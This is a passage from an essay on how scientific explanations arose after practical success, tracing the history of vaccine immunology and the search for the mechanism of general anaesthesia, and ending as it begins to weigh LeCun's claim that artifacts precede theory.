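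The following spring, Pasteur agreed to a public test of his own anthrax vaccine at Pouilly-le-Fort, near Paris. His *Vaccinating for Anthrax on a Large Scale and Successfully* sets out the agreement, in which he predicted that, of 50 sheep, the 25 vaccinated would all live and the 25 unvaccinated would all die. Ten more would receive nothing, for comparison. The local agricultural society then replaced two of the sheep with goats and added ten cattle. The farm belonged to Hippolyte Rossignol, a veterinarian who did not believe in germ theory. Rossignol chose the animals and observed them throughout, according to *Scrutiny or public spectacle?* (Prabhu, 2026).

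Pasteur's team vaccinated half the animals on 5 May and again, with a stronger preparation, on 17 May. On 31 May they injected both groups with virulent anthrax, alternating between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals to make the comparison fairer. By the end of 2 June the results were:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 24 healthy | 24 dead |
| Goats | 1 healthy | 1 dead |
| Cattle | 6 healthy | 4 alive, with fever and large swellings |

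One vaccinated ewe died soon afterwards, but she was carrying a dead fetus, which may have been the cause.

Pasteur's colleague Charles Chamberland had made the vaccine by treating the bacteria with an antiseptic, potassium dichromate. Toussaint had used a different antiseptic in the same way the summer before. The audience assumed that the vaccine was a live culture weakened by heat and air, since that was the one Pasteur had described. Pasteur kept the antiseptic secret, and it came out only in the 1970s, when his notebooks became public. Smith calls the vaccine dead, while Cavaillon and Legout say that the antiseptic weakened the bacteria. If Smith is right, Pasteur's greatest public success contradicted his theory of immunity. The theory had a problem either way, because his team had found that microbes grow very well in the blood of immune animals, as the zoologist Ilya Mechnikov recalled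 in *On the Present State of the Question of Immunity in Infectious Diseases* (1908).

Unlike Carnot's theory of heat, which was false but helped him, Pasteur's false theory of immunity mostly hindered his work. He forbade his assistants to publish their method of weakening the anthrax bacterium with an antiseptic until they had found a way to do it with oxygen. Veterinarians had vaccinated some 3.4 million animals against anthrax by 1894, according to Prabhu, yet nobody could reliably tell a good batch from a bad one. In 1887 a vaccination organised from Odessa killed 3,549 sheep, or 80 per cent of the flock.

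### What the blood of immunised animals contained

Emil Behring, a German army doctor, came to study immunity through his work on disinfectants. He wanted something that would stop an infection inside the body, and animals tolerated blood serum, the fluid left after blood clots, much better than chemicals. In 1890 he and Shibasaburo Kitasato, a Japanese bacteriologist, immunised rabbits against tetanus, injected the rabbits' blood into the abdomens of mice, and then gave the mice tetanus. Kaufmann (2017), in *Remembering Emil von Behring*, reports that the rabbits' serum protected the mice against both the live bacteria and the poison they make. Serum without cells also worked, according to Behring's conclusions as listed in *Behring, Emil von*.

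At least part of the rabbits' immunity therefore came from something dissolved in their blood, which Behring called an antitoxin and immunologists now call an antibody. This was a fairly pure case of inspection, since Behring and Kitasato removed one part of an immunised animal and found that it worked by itself. The result was also strong evidence against Pasteur's theory, because injecting blood cannot transfer the lack of a nutrient. The discovery was useful almost immediately. In an 1894 report on 220 children with diphtheria, 77 per cent recovered after receiving serum, including nearly all of those who received it within two days of diagnosis.

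Paul Ehrlich, who worked out how to measure the strength of a serum, based his explanation of where antibodies come from on nutrition, as Kaufmann (2019) points out in *Immunology's Coming of Age*. He supposed that a cell has many kinds of receptor on its surface, each of which binds a particular nutrient. A toxin happens to fit one kind and blocks it. The cell then makes too many replacements and sheds the surplus into the blood, where the loose receptors bind the toxin before it reaches a cell. On this view an antibody is a shed receptor, which would explain why it fits the toxin and why there is more of it after immunisation. Ehrlich took the idea of the receptor from the theory of how cells feed, although his data came from immunised animals.

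The Austrian scientist Karl Landsteiner later made Ehrlich's theory hard to believe. He attached small artificial chemicals to proteins and injected them into animals, and the animals made antibodies against the chemicals. An animal was unlikely to have a feeding receptor already in place for a newly invented chemical. Many immunologists turned instead to the idea that the antigen, the substance an antibody binds to, acts as a mould on which the body shapes the antibody. Living Control Systems' *The Immune System* quotes the historian Debra Jan Bibel, who says that such a template "seemed more logical" at the time.

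### A splinter in a starfish

Mechnikov was studying the origin of the digestive organs when he noticed that certain wandering cells in animals swallow foreign particles, even though they take no part in digesting food. He concluded that these cells were left over from the digestive system of more primitive animals, and he guessed that they now defended the body.

In Messina in the early 1880s he tested the guess on starfish larvae, which are transparent. He pushed splinters into them and found the next day that wandering cells had formed a thick cushion around each splinter. The larvae have no blood vessels or nerves, so the cells had gathered without either. He then watched water fleas that had swallowed the needle-shaped spores of a parasite. Usually the fleas' wandering cells surrounded and digested the spores, but sometimes the parasite multiplied and destroyed the cells.

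*A short history of innate immunity* counts more than 30 reports of cells swallowing things before Mechnikov's first paper on the subject, and one Italian researcher had speculated in 1872 that cells might swallow germs. But pus is full of white blood cells, and many scientists thought these cells caused disease or helped spread it. Mechnikov's evolutionary argument gave them a reason to think the cells protected against disease.

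His decisive test in higher animals used a vaccine. When he injected anthrax bacteria under the skin of ordinary rabbits and guinea pigs, the bacteria floated free in fluid with hardly any white cells nearby. In animals vaccinated against anthrax, white cells gathered at the injection site, swallowed the bacteria and sometimes killed them within hours. An idea from zoology had explained something about vaccination that researchers studying serum had missed.

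Scientists argued for years over whether serum or cells were responsible for immunity. In the early twentieth century, the English bacteriologist Almroth Wright showed that antibodies in serum make it easier for white cells to swallow bacteria, so both were part of the same process.

### Clonal selection

The template theory explained how the body could make an antibody against an artificial chemical. But it did not explain why the body usually makes no antibodies against itself, or why it responds faster the second time it meets a microbe.

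In 1955 Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, proposed that the blood contains small amounts of a great many antibodies before any infection. An antigen picks out the ones that fit and carries them to cells that make more of the same kind. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* notes that this was a deliberate return to Ehrlich. Frank Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian virologist, realised that the idea would make better sense if the antigen picked out cells instead of loose antibodies, because cells can reproduce. In 1957 he published the clonal selection theory, which works as follows:

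1. As immune cells develop, random genetic changes give each cell the pattern for one kind of antibody. The cell carries receptors with that pattern on its surface.
2. The body gets rid of cells whose receptors fit its own molecules, or keeps them inactive.
3. An antigen enters the body and drifts among millions of cells until it meets one with a receptor that fits.
4. The contact makes that cell divide into 2, 4, 8 and so on. Ten divisions produce 1,024 cells, and twenty produce over a million. They all make the same antibody, and the whole family is called a clone.
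5. Some of the clone survive after the infection, so the next time the same antigen arrives there are many matching cells instead of a few.

A vaccine supplies the antigen without the disease, and the clone is already large when the real microbe turns up.

Burnet's theory is Darwinian. Antibodies vary at random, and an antigen selects from those that already exist, much as a dry summer selects drought-resistant plants. This explains why the body can make antibodies to Landsteiner's artificial chemicals, since a large enough random collection will contain something that fits almost anything. Geneticists later found how the body produces such a collection. To make one half of a human antibody, a cell joins three gene segments, choosing from about 40 of the first kind, 23 of the second and 6 of the third, which allows about 5,500 combinations. The other half has about 320 possible combinations,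 which brings the total to nearly 1.8 million, and random changes where the segments join add many more.

At first Burnet had no experiments to support him. *Toward a molecular understanding of adaptive immunity* quotes his standard of proof, that single cells from a non-immune animal should grow into clones that each make one antibody. In 1958 his student Gustav Nossal and the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg immunised rats against two kinds of *Salmonella* and put single cells from them into tiny droplets. Some cells made an antibody that stopped one kind of bacterium from swimming, and some stopped the other kind, but none stopped both. *Clonal selection theory*, a page from WEHI, the Melbourne institute that Burnet directed, calls this the first experimental proof. The experiment fell short of Burnet's standard because the rats were already immune. A cell that moulded its antibody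 on the first antigen it met, and then kept making that antibody, might have given the same result. Genetic evidence later ruled out moulding.

Burnet modeled his theory on evolution, but its origins were also fairly close to vaccine research. Jerne had spent years measuring antibodies at the Danish State Serum Institute, and Burnet drew on his own institute's studies of autoimmune diseases.

### The "dirty little secret"

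By the 1920s manufacturers could make a diphtheria vaccine by treating the toxin with formaldehyde to make it harmless. In 1926 the British immunologist Alexander Glenny and his colleagues found that animals responded much more strongly if the vaccine also contained alum, an aluminium salt. An additive that does this is called an adjuvant. Aluminium salts have been among the main adjuvants in licensed vaccines ever since.

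Clonal selection doesn't explain why an adjuvant should be necessary. According to the theory, a cell should multiply when it meets an antigen that fits it. Yet many purified proteins cause little or no response when injected alone, and *Living in a Hostile World* explains that a foreign antigen can even switch immune cells off if other cells do not assist. Immunologists knew they had to add an adjuvant to get a response, and in 1989 Charles Janeway, an immunologist at Yale, called this "the immunologist's dirty little secret".

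He also proposed an explanation, which *Heat Shock Proteins* summarises. Because the receptors in clonal selection are random, a cell that fits a protein cannot tell whether it comes from a plague bacterium or from harmless food. Something else has to supply that information, and Janeway thought it was the older defences that animals had before antibodies evolved. He predicted that these defences include inherited receptors, which he called pattern-recognition receptors. They would fit molecules that many microbes share and that animals do not make, and the matching clone would expand only after they had detected such a molecule. That would explain why a strong adjuvant popular in laboratories contained killed bacteria, which immunologists had been using without knowing that they supplied the necessary signal.

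*An integrated view of immunological tolerance* objects that experimenters had often chosen those proteins because they were weak antigens. More complex antigens, such as foreign red blood cells, provoke a response much more readily. This is a fair objection to the idea that every antigen needs an adjuvant. But Janeway had also predicted a kind of receptor that people could look for, and they found it within ten years.

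Fruit-fly geneticists already knew of a gene called *Toll*, which an embryo needs to form a distinct back and belly. In 1996 Bruno Lemaitre, Jules Hoffmann and colleagues in Strasbourg found that adult flies with a defective Toll pathway died easily of fungal infections. The next year Janeway and Ruslan Medzhitov identified a similar human gene. When they activated its protein in human cells, the cells produced the signals that immune cells need before responding.

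The best evidence about what such a receptor detects came from mice that survived normally lethal doses of endotoxin, a molecule from the outer wall of many bacteria. In 1998 Bruce Beutler and colleagues traced their resistance to a fault in a single gene, a relative of *Toll*. Endotoxin is the sort of molecule Janeway had in mind, since many bacteria make it and animals don't. Drug companies have since made adjuvants to activate these receptors. One adjuvant, CpG 1018, imitates bacterial DNA and is part of a hepatitis B vaccine licensed in 2017.

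Alum, however, contains nothing from a microbe. *Unravelling the Role of DNA Sensing in Alum Adjuvant Activity* reports that alum still works in mice that lack the proteins that relay signals from Toll-like receptors. The best theory of adjuvants therefore doesn't explain alum, the adjuvant doctors have used longest.

Glenny thought that alum holds the antigen and releases it slowly. *Advances in Infectious Disease Vaccine Adjuvants* cites studies in which this store dwindled within 14 days of injection without affecting the immune response. Alum may also work through the NLRP3 inflammasome, a group of proteins inside cells that reacts to signs of damage. Some researchers found that mice without it respond poorly to alum, while others found hardly any difference, according to *Basic Properties and Development Status of Aluminum Adjuvants Used for Vaccines*. In January 2026, *Could artificial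 intelligence gradually replace classical adjuvants?* still described the mechanisms that adjuvants share as "yet to be fully understood".

### Reading the response to a yellow fever vaccine

The yellow fever vaccine, YF-17D, is a live virus that Max Theiler and his colleagues developed in the 1930s by growing it in animal tissues until it was no longer dangerous. It is one of the most effective vaccines in existence, and Theiler developed it without the theories of clonal selection or pattern recognition. In 2009 Troy Querec, Bali Pulendran and colleagues used new instruments to study its effects in people.

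Researchers vaccinated 15 healthy adults and took blood before and several times afterwards. They measured the activity of thousands of genes in the blood cells and counted cells of different types. Then they compared the early samples with the strength of each person's later response, measured on day 15 by T cells that kill infected cells and on day 60 by antibodies. *Systems biology from virus to humans* reports that genes for detecting and resisting viruses became more active within 3 to 7 days. Most of the volunteers showed this pattern, so it did little to distinguish strong responders from weak ones.

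Querec and his colleagues therefore had a computer search for small sets of genes that did separate the two, and tested these sets on ten people vaccinated in a second trial. The best sets predicted who would have a strong T-cell response with up to 90 per cent accuracy, and a strong antibody response with up to 100 per cent. One of the genes, *EIF2AK4*, helps cells shut down most protein production under stress. Another, *TNFRSF17*, codes for a receptor that responds to a growth factor for antibody-making cells, as *The Role of Systems Vaccinology in Understanding the Immune Defects to Vaccination* explains.

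With ten people in the second group, one wrong guess changes the score by ten percentage points. Tossing a coin for each person would get at least nine right about once in a hundred attempts, and "up to" means that these were the best of several sets. Still, the predictions concerned new people, and one of them led to further research. In 2014 Pulendran's group reported that mice without *EIF2AK4* had a weaker T-cell response to the vaccine, which suggests that the gene helps cause a good response and isn't just a sign of one.

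More recent studies try to predict a person's response before vaccination. Santos-Peral, Zaucha and colleagues (2025), in *Basal T cell activation predicts yellow fever vaccine response*, found that the state of a person's T cells beforehand helped predict the response, independently of sex-related differences and of infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that alters the immune system. *Integrative mapping of preexisting influenza immune landscapes predicts vaccine response* (2025) sorted people by how they responded to a live flu vaccine. One group of 74 developed broad antibodies in the blood but no significant response in IgA, the type of antibody that protects the nose and throat. The researchers then tried to predict each person's group from measurements taken before vaccination, including antibodies, T cells and the amount of pneumonia-causing bacteria the person carried.

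At the drug company Merck, Ji, Bekkari and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning insights into vaccine adjuvants and immune outcomes*, trained neural networks to predict antibody levels from gene activity in vaccinated monkeys, then analysed the networks for clues about what adjuvants do. They say choosing an adjuvant still "heavily relies on empirical experiments". *From prophylaxis to precision immunotherapy via engineering vaccine platforms* (2026) calls this combination of large-scale measurement and AI "an important conceptual shift". But so far, most of these results are closer to empirical laws than to explanations.

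### How much came from vaccination

Vaccination raised most of the problems, from Pasteur's search for more vaccines to Janeway's question about adjuvants. Mechnikov is the main exception.

The concepts have more mixed origins. The idea of antitoxins came directly from studying immunised animals, but germ theory came largely from work on fermentation, Ehrlich's receptors from nutrition, and Mechnikov's defending cells from zoology. Burnet's and Janeway's ideas are harder to classify because both men reasoned from evolution to explain immune responses. If a concept is classified by what its inventor wanted to explain, their ideas count mostly as products of immunology.

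Nearly all of these researchers were explaining the body rather than the vaccine. Analysing the vaccine itself would have taught them little, so they gave it to animals and studied the animals, much as other researchers used aspirin to probe the body. Immunised animals provided the decisive observations about antitoxins and about single cells that make single antibodies, but those about pattern recognition came from unvaccinated flies and mice.

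Scientific explanations improved some vaccines more than others. Germ theory turned Jenner's single vaccine into a general method, and work on antitoxins led to modern vaccines against diphtheria and tetanus. But both vaccines still contain an aluminium salt, and doctors still use Theiler's virus to protect travellers from yellow fever.

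## Anaesthesia: does a reliable law count as an explanation?

Vaccine makers have used alum for a century without an agreed account of how it works, and anaesthetists have used their drugs for even longer without one. But since about 1900 anaesthetists have had a simple rule that predicts how strong an anaesthetic a substance will be. Researchers never found such a rule for adjuvants like alum. The anaesthetic rule is fairly accurate, but it led most scientists to accept a mechanism that now looks wrong, at least in its original form.

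### Different molecules, the same state

In 1846 the dentist William Morton gave the first public demonstration of surgical anaesthesia with ether, at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Doctors soon discovered that many other substances worked too (Zeller, Jurd and colleagues, 2008, *Inhibitory Ligand-Gated Ion Channels as Substrates for General Anesthetic Actions*), and their structures vary widely. Chloroform is a carbon atom with one hydrogen and three chlorines attached, nitrous oxide (laughing gas) is two nitrogens and an oxygen, and xenon is a single atom that hardly reacts with anything. Injected anaesthetics are just as varied. *General Anesthetics* (Čižmáriková, Habala and Valentová, 2025) lists barbiturates, steroids and a phenol among them.

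This is odd, because drugs with the same effect usually resemble each other. Aspirin's relatives must all fit the same channel in one enzyme, but it is hard to imagine a site that would fit both a steroid and an atom of xenon. Max Kelz and George Mashour note that anaesthetics also affect organisms as different as single-celled paramecia, plants and primates. Early researchers therefore looked for a general property that all these substances share.

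### The Meyer–Overton rule

Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found such a property around 1900. According to *Effect of Local and General Anesthetics on Interfacial Water*, Meyer measured how readily the substances dissolved in olive oil, his stand-in for the fatty molecules in brain cells, and then tested them on tadpoles. His tadpole experiments were imprecise, but they showed clearly that the more readily a substance dissolves in oil, the less of it is needed to anaesthetise an animal.

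For gases, anyone can check the rule with two numbers. One is the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, the concentration in the lungs that keeps half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts the skin. The other is the oil/gas partition coefficient. If a gas has a coefficient of 100, a litre of oil in contact with it takes up 100 times as much as a litre of the gas mixture contains. These are the values for three anaesthetics in a table from Western University of Health Sciences, with each MAC converted to a pressure:

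| | Effective pressure (atm) | Oil/gas coefficient | Product (atm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0115 | 97 | 1.12 |
| Halothane | 0.0075 | 220 | 1.65 |

At the concentration of gas at which a patient stops moving, a litre of oil would hold about 1.5 litres of nitrous oxide, 1.1 of isoflurane or 1.7 of halothane. The largest of these amounts is only about one and a half times the smallest, although halothane is 140 times as potent as nitrous oxide. Anaesthesia therefore seems to depend on how many molecules dissolve and hardly at all on which ones they are.

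The rule can also predict the strength of a gas that nobody has tried. The average product in the table is about 1.4. Sevoflurane has a coefficient of 53, so its MAC should be about 1.4/53, or 2.6 per cent, and the measured figure is 2.5. Chloroform fits less well, because its coefficient of 400 implies a MAC of 0.35 per cent, less than half the real figure of 0.77. LITFL's *Inhalational Anaesthetics*, a guide for doctors in training, notes that the product is not constant, as it would be if the rule held exactly.

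Still, biologists rarely find a relationship this regular. *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics* cites a correlation of 0.997 between potency and solubility, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and potencies that range over 100,000-fold. One researcher called the relationship among "the most powerful correlations in biological systems".

The idea that only the total amount matters is also useful in the operating theatre, because the effects of inhaled anaesthetics add up. Nitrous oxide cannot anaesthetise a patient on its own at normal pressure, since the dose needed is more than one atmosphere, which would leave no room for oxygen. But half an atmosphere of it supplies 48 per cent of the required dose, and 0.6 per cent isoflurane, about half its usual concentration, supplies the rest.

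### From oil to membranes

A nerve cell's membrane consists of two layers of fatty molecules, called lipids, with proteins embedded in them. Some of these proteins are ion channels, which control whether the cell fires by letting charged atoms in or out. If anaesthetics work by dissolving in something oily, the lipids are the obvious candidate.

Scientists who favoured this idea suggested several ways dissolved molecules could stop a cell from firing. The molecules might make the membrane more fluid, or change the pressure it exerts on the channels. According to the critical volume hypothesis, anaesthesia begins once the molecules have swollen the membrane by a certain amount. Experimenters confirmed that anaesthetics expand the membranes of red blood cells, and found that high pressure can reverse anaesthesia, as if it squeezed the membrane back to its normal size.

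The lipid theories explained why xenon and ether could have the same effect, since neither has to fit a binding site. They also explained why the effects of different gases add up. Both successes help account for the theories' dominance through most of the twentieth century. Temperature was a problem for them, because a mild fever makes membranes more fluid, as anaesthetics do, but doesn't make people unconscious.

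The rule implies only that anaesthetics act at a site whose physical properties resemble those of olive oil. Ueda and Matsuki (2000) stress in *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule* that this site could be in a lipid or a protein, because proteins also have oily regions. Meyer had chosen olive oil to represent the fat in brain cells, so the conclusion that the site was fat was partly built into the experiment.

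### A firefly enzyme

Nicholas Franks and William Lieb, working in London, drew attention to this gap. They had already argued that ordinary doses of anaesthetic barely change the structure of lipid membranes, and supporters of the lipid theories had attacked them vigorously for it. In *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984), they reported an experiment with no lipids at all.

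They used luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. It dissolves in water, so they could purify it until no membrane remained, and its light shows how well it is working. They tested a series of anaesthetics, including halothane, chloroform, alcohols, ketones and ethers, and measured how much of each halved the enzyme's activity. The amounts were essentially the same as those that anaesthetise animals, over a 100,000-fold range of potency.

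Franks and Lieb also found that the anaesthetics competed with luciferin, the molecule that the enzyme normally acts on. The more luciferin there was, the less effect the drug had, which suggests that both bind to the same pocket. Luciferase has nothing to do with human consciousness, so the experiment could not identify the target in the brain. But a single protein had reproduced the correlation that people had taken as the main evidence that anaesthetics act on lipids.

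### Where solubility fails

Other researchers looked for substances whose potency didn't match their solubility in oil. Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Both forms dissolve equally well in oil, but a protein pocket can fit one better than the other.

Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, has two mirror-image forms. One is about five times as potent as the other, according to Čižmáriková and colleagues, although both disturb lipid membranes equally. The evidence for such a difference is weaker for inhaled anaesthetics. OpenAnesthesia's *Meyer-Overton Correlation* cites two experiments on rats in which one form of isoflurane was more potent than the other, by 53 per cent in one experiment and about 40 per cent in the second. Čižmáriková and colleagues cite another experiment that found no difference. Two forms can also differ in potency without acting differently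 at the target. One form of the barbiturate hexobarbital works in rats at 43 milligrams per kilogram while the other takes more than 114, apparently because more of the first form gets into the brain.

Long molecules provide a clearer test of the lipid theories. Within a family such as the alcohols, each extra carbon atom makes the molecule more soluble in oil and, up to a point, more potent. Beyond that point, the anaesthetic effect disappears. Butanol, with four carbons, is an anaesthetic, but tridecanol, with thirteen, is not. This makes sense if the molecules have to fit into a pocket of limited size. The lipid theories could still be right, though, because a membrane is a thin, orderly sheet, and long molecules may not enter it as easily as they enter a beaker of oil.

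Koblin, Chortkoff and colleagues (1994), in *Polyhalogenated and perfluorinated compounds that disobey the Meyer-Overton hypothesis*, gave rats 14 compounds rich in fluorine and other halogens, then stimulated each rat's tail electrically and noted whether it moved. For ordinary anaesthetics, the pressure needed to prevent movement multiplied by the compound's solubility in oil is about 1.8 atmospheres. Nine of the compounds worked only when this product was between 3.7 and 24.8 atmospheres, which means they required roughly two to fourteen times the concentration in oil that the rule predicts.

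The other five did not anaesthetise the rats. They dissolved in fat, reached the brain and were present at pressures that should have been enough, but they made the animals more excitable. They also tended to increase the amount of desflurane, a normal anaesthetic, that a rat needed. Koblin and colleagues saw that such compounds would be useful for testing any theory of anaesthesia. If an inactive compound makes membranes swell as much as an anaesthetic does, for example, then swelling cannot be the cause of anaesthesia.

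### One amino acid in a mouse

By the 1990s the most promising protein was the GABA-A receptor. GABA is the main chemical that nerve cells in the brain use to quieten each other. The receptor is a channel made of five subunits. When GABA binds to it, the channel opens and chloride flows into the cell, which usually makes the cell less likely to fire. Zeller and colleagues note that etomidate, propofol, barbiturates, isoflurane and sevoflurane all make the receptor more active at the concentrations doctors use. Ketamine and nitrous oxide hardly affect it.

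Researchers learned which parts of the receptor mattered by changing its amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The β2 and β3 subunits have asparagine at position 265, while the β1 subunit has serine there, and receptors containing β1 are about ten times less sensitive to etomidate. A related receptor in fruit flies has methionine at the matching position and does not respond to etomidate. When researchers put methionine at position 265 in the β2 or β3 subunit, etomidate and propofol lost most of their effect.

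These experiments used receptors in cells or tissue, where anaesthetics also alter many other channels. To learn which channels matter in an animal, Rachel Jurd, Uwe Rudolph and colleagues bred mice with methionine at position 265 of the β3 subunit and published the results in 2003. Deleting the subunit would have been harder to interpret, because animals often compensate for a missing gene. Mice without the α1 subunit, for instance, make more α2 and α3. Diazepam (Valium) still slows these mice down, even though other experiments show that it normally sedates mice through α1.

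Zeller and colleagues describe tests on groups of 6 to 12 mice. A deeply anaesthetised mouse does not pull its hind foot away from a pinch. Etomidate at 10 or 15 milligrams per kilogram, and propofol at 20 or 30, abolished this reflex in normal mice but not in the mutants. At the highest doses, etomidate (15 milligrams per kilogram) killed 50 per cent of the normal mice and propofol (40) killed 58 per cent, but neither drug killed any mutants. As a check, the team tried alphaxalone, a steroid anaesthetic that still acts on the altered receptor. It worked about equally well on both kinds of mouse, so the mutants were not resistant to anaesthetics in general.

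This is very strong evidence that etomidate and propofol stop movement by acting on receptors with a β3 subunit. But the mutants still lost their righting reflex, the ability to roll upright when placed on their backs. Researchers treat this loss as a rough sign of unconsciousness. The mutants regained the reflex sooner than normal mice, but because they lost it at all, other receptors must also contribute to unconsciousness. Memory loss seems to be a separate effect, because in mice without the α5 subunit, etomidate abolished the righting reflex for as long as usual but no longer impaired memory.

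In 2020 Ryan Hibbs and colleagues used electron microscopy to image GABA-A receptors with etomidate or propofol attached. Both drugs sat between two subunits, in the part of the receptor that crosses the membrane, close to position 265. The site is a greasy pocket in a protein, much as the luciferase experiment had suggested.

The targets of inhaled anaesthetics, which raised the original puzzle, have been much harder to identify. Liao, Sonner and colleagues report in *β3-containing gamma-aminobutyric acidA receptors are not major targets* that mice with the same mutation need only 16 per cent more enflurane and 21 per cent more halothane. They conclude that these receptors are not major targets of isoflurane either.

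### A new lipid theory

Supporters of a lipid mechanism have since proposed a more specific one. Pavel, Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Studies on the mechanism of general anesthesia*, argue that inhaled anaesthetics act on lipid rafts, small patches of membrane rich in cholesterol. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. An enzyme called PLD2 normally sits in the rafts.
2. The anaesthetic disrupts the rafts, and PLD2 moves out.
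3. PLD2 then produces a lipid called phosphatidic acid.
4. This lipid opens TREK-1, a channel that lets potassium out of the cell and makes it less likely to fire.

Pavel and colleagues tested several of the steps. When they replaced the enzyme PLD2 with an inactive version, chloroform and isoflurane no longer opened TREK-1. A related channel, TRAAK, normally does not respond to anaesthetics, but it became sensitive when they placed PLD2 beside it. Flies that lacked the enzyme were harder to anaesthetise. Fly researchers Bruno van Swinderen and Adam Hines responded with a critical letter, and the team published a reply defending its conclusions.

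*Membrane phospholipids control gating of the mechanosensitive potassium leak channel TREK1* supports the last step. It describes the structure of the channel with phosphatidic acid attached. The lipid's tail slips into a pocket near the narrowest part of the channel and changes the channel's shape in a way known to activate it. But an anaesthetic may not need the lipid. In *Mechanistic insights into volatile anesthetic modulation of K2P channels*, Wague, Joseph and colleagues (2020) used a relative of isoflurane that sticks to whatever it is touching when light activates it, and found a place where it binds directly to TREK-1.

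It is also unclear how much TREK-1 matters. *Role of TREK-1 in Health and Disease* cites experiments in which mice without the channel were less sensitive to chloroform, halothane and three other inhaled anaesthetics. In 2023, other researchers tested two mouse strains without the channel and found no resistance. Normal mice needed 1.30 per cent halothane and both mutant strains needed 1.27. These mutants may have compensated for the missing channel, as mice without α1 do, but then it is hard to see why the earlier mutants didn't.

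If the new theory is right, Meyer and Overton's followers correctly suspected that anaesthetics act on the membrane but misunderstood nearly everything that happens there. The two sides also disagree less than they used to, since both now think that anaesthetics ultimately work by changing what ion channels do. Čižmáriková and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scientists had still not reached final agreement on the mechanism.

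### From a channel to an unconscious patient

If researchers knew every binding site of every anaesthetic, they could explain why particular cells fire less often, but they would still have to explain why the patient loses consciousness.

The Meyer–Overton rule is less helpful here than it seems, because MAC measures whether a patient moves in response to an incision, which depends largely on the spinal cord. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues disconnected the forebrains of rats and found that keeping the animals still took about as much isoflurane as before. A century of precise correlations may therefore have had more to do with reflexes than with awareness.

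*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews evidence that many brain cells keep firing under anaesthesia and that the brain may still respond to sounds or touch. But coordination between regions usually breaks down. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* describes recordings from inside the cortex in which propofol uncoupled two kinds of rhythm that normally work together. Slower rhythms carry signals down from higher areas, such as what the brain expects to hear, and faster ones carry sensory signals up. A sound may reach the auditory cortex but get no further.

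Drugs with different molecular targets all seem to disrupt connections between the frontal and parietal parts of the brain, and *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* suggests that this could be their common pathway. That would answer the original puzzle, because xenon and propofol would not need to share a binding site, or even a physical property, if they disrupted the same communication in different ways.

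Ketamine is a difficult case for this idea. Much of the brain remains active under ketamine, and patients may have vivid inner experiences while unaware of the surgery. Kordas warns that a patient who doesn't respond and remembers nothing afterwards may still have been conscious. This makes the experiments hard to interpret, because researchers usually have to judge consciousness by what people do or report.

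Better measurements might help. *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* compares a sedative with ordinary sleep, using electrodes inside patients' heads. The patients hear sounds that contain surprises, some within a short sequence and others only in relation to earlier sequences. To notice the second kind, the brain needs to keep track of a longer stretch of time, so a missing response could be a sign of lost consciousness. *Tensor decomposition reveals discrete cortical reorganization under graded propofol anesthesia* analyses brain waves recorded from 17 surgical patients as their dose of propofol rose in stages. It describes a discrete reorganisation of activity rather than a smooth fading, although the sample is small.

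Theories of consciousness offer a possible reason why lost coordination matters. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many regions at once. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system works as a whole that cannot be divided into independent parts. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* notes that both theories attribute unconsciousness under anaesthesia to the loss of large-scale integration. Since both predict the same broad result, finding it doesn't show which theory is right. The breakdown in communication may also be something that accompanies unconsciousness without causing it.

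### What the rule explained

Whether the Meyer–Overton rule counts as an explanation depends on the question. It explains reasonably well why halothane is stronger than nitrous oxide. Halothane dissolves far better in oil, so more of it reaches an oily target from the same concentration in the lungs. This holds whether the target is a lipid or a pocket in a protein. But the rule cannot explain why either gas causes unconsciousness.

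The law was also a good constraint on theories, since a theory that could not account for such a strong pattern was probably wrong. But too many theories could account for it. Every membrane theory fit the pattern, and so did a firefly enzyme. Scientists learned more from the exceptions, such as the five compounds that excited rats without anaesthetising them, because rival mechanisms gave different predictions about them. Researchers who try to infer how neural networks work from scaling laws may face a similar problem, because several mechanisms could fit the same law equally well.

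The problem came from anaesthetics, and Meyer and Overton found their law by studying them directly. Most of the concepts researchers have used to explain the law came from research on other subjects. Chemists had developed partition coefficients to describe how substances divide between liquids. Physiologists worked out what GABA does in the 1950s, partly from the nerves of crayfish and lobsters. Theorists of consciousness mostly wanted to explain the waking mind.

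The decisive observations came from testing anaesthetics on tadpoles, mice and a firefly enzyme. Aspirin was also explained by testing the drug and observing its effects, but with anaesthetics, researchers had a law for most of a century before they could identify a convincing target, and they still know only part of the mechanism.

The receptor research predicted that changing one amino acid would protect a mouse from two drugs, but it has done less to produce new anaesthetics. Researchers now know etomidate's target better than almost any other anaesthetic's, but chemists came across the drug among compounds they had been studying as treatments for fungal infections.

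## Are the usual examples fairly chosen?

People cite steam engines, aspirin, vaccines and anaesthetics because they all worked before anyone understood them, so these examples don't show how often practice comes before theory. Even if theory came first for eighty out of a hundred important inventions, a writer could still find twenty where practice came first, and they would look just as impressive as if theory had come first for only twenty.

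Inventions that grew out of theory rarely come up in this kind of argument because they never puzzled anyone for long. Albert Einstein described stimulated emission, the process that lasers depend on, in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, so nobody spent decades using lasers without knowing why they worked.

This bias is a serious problem for LeCun's claim that artifacts "almost always" come first. It matters less for the question of where explanations come from, because that question arises only when something worked before anyone could explain it. Neural networks are in that position, so it makes sense to compare them with similar cases. But the usual examples are also famous, and they leave out devices that nobody ever explained, since somebody eventually explained most of them at least in part.

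### Which theory goes with which device

LeCun matched each of his five devices with a theory, and the order sometimes depends on which theory he picked. He paired radio and data communication with information theory, which Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published in 1948. Shannon's best-known formula is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

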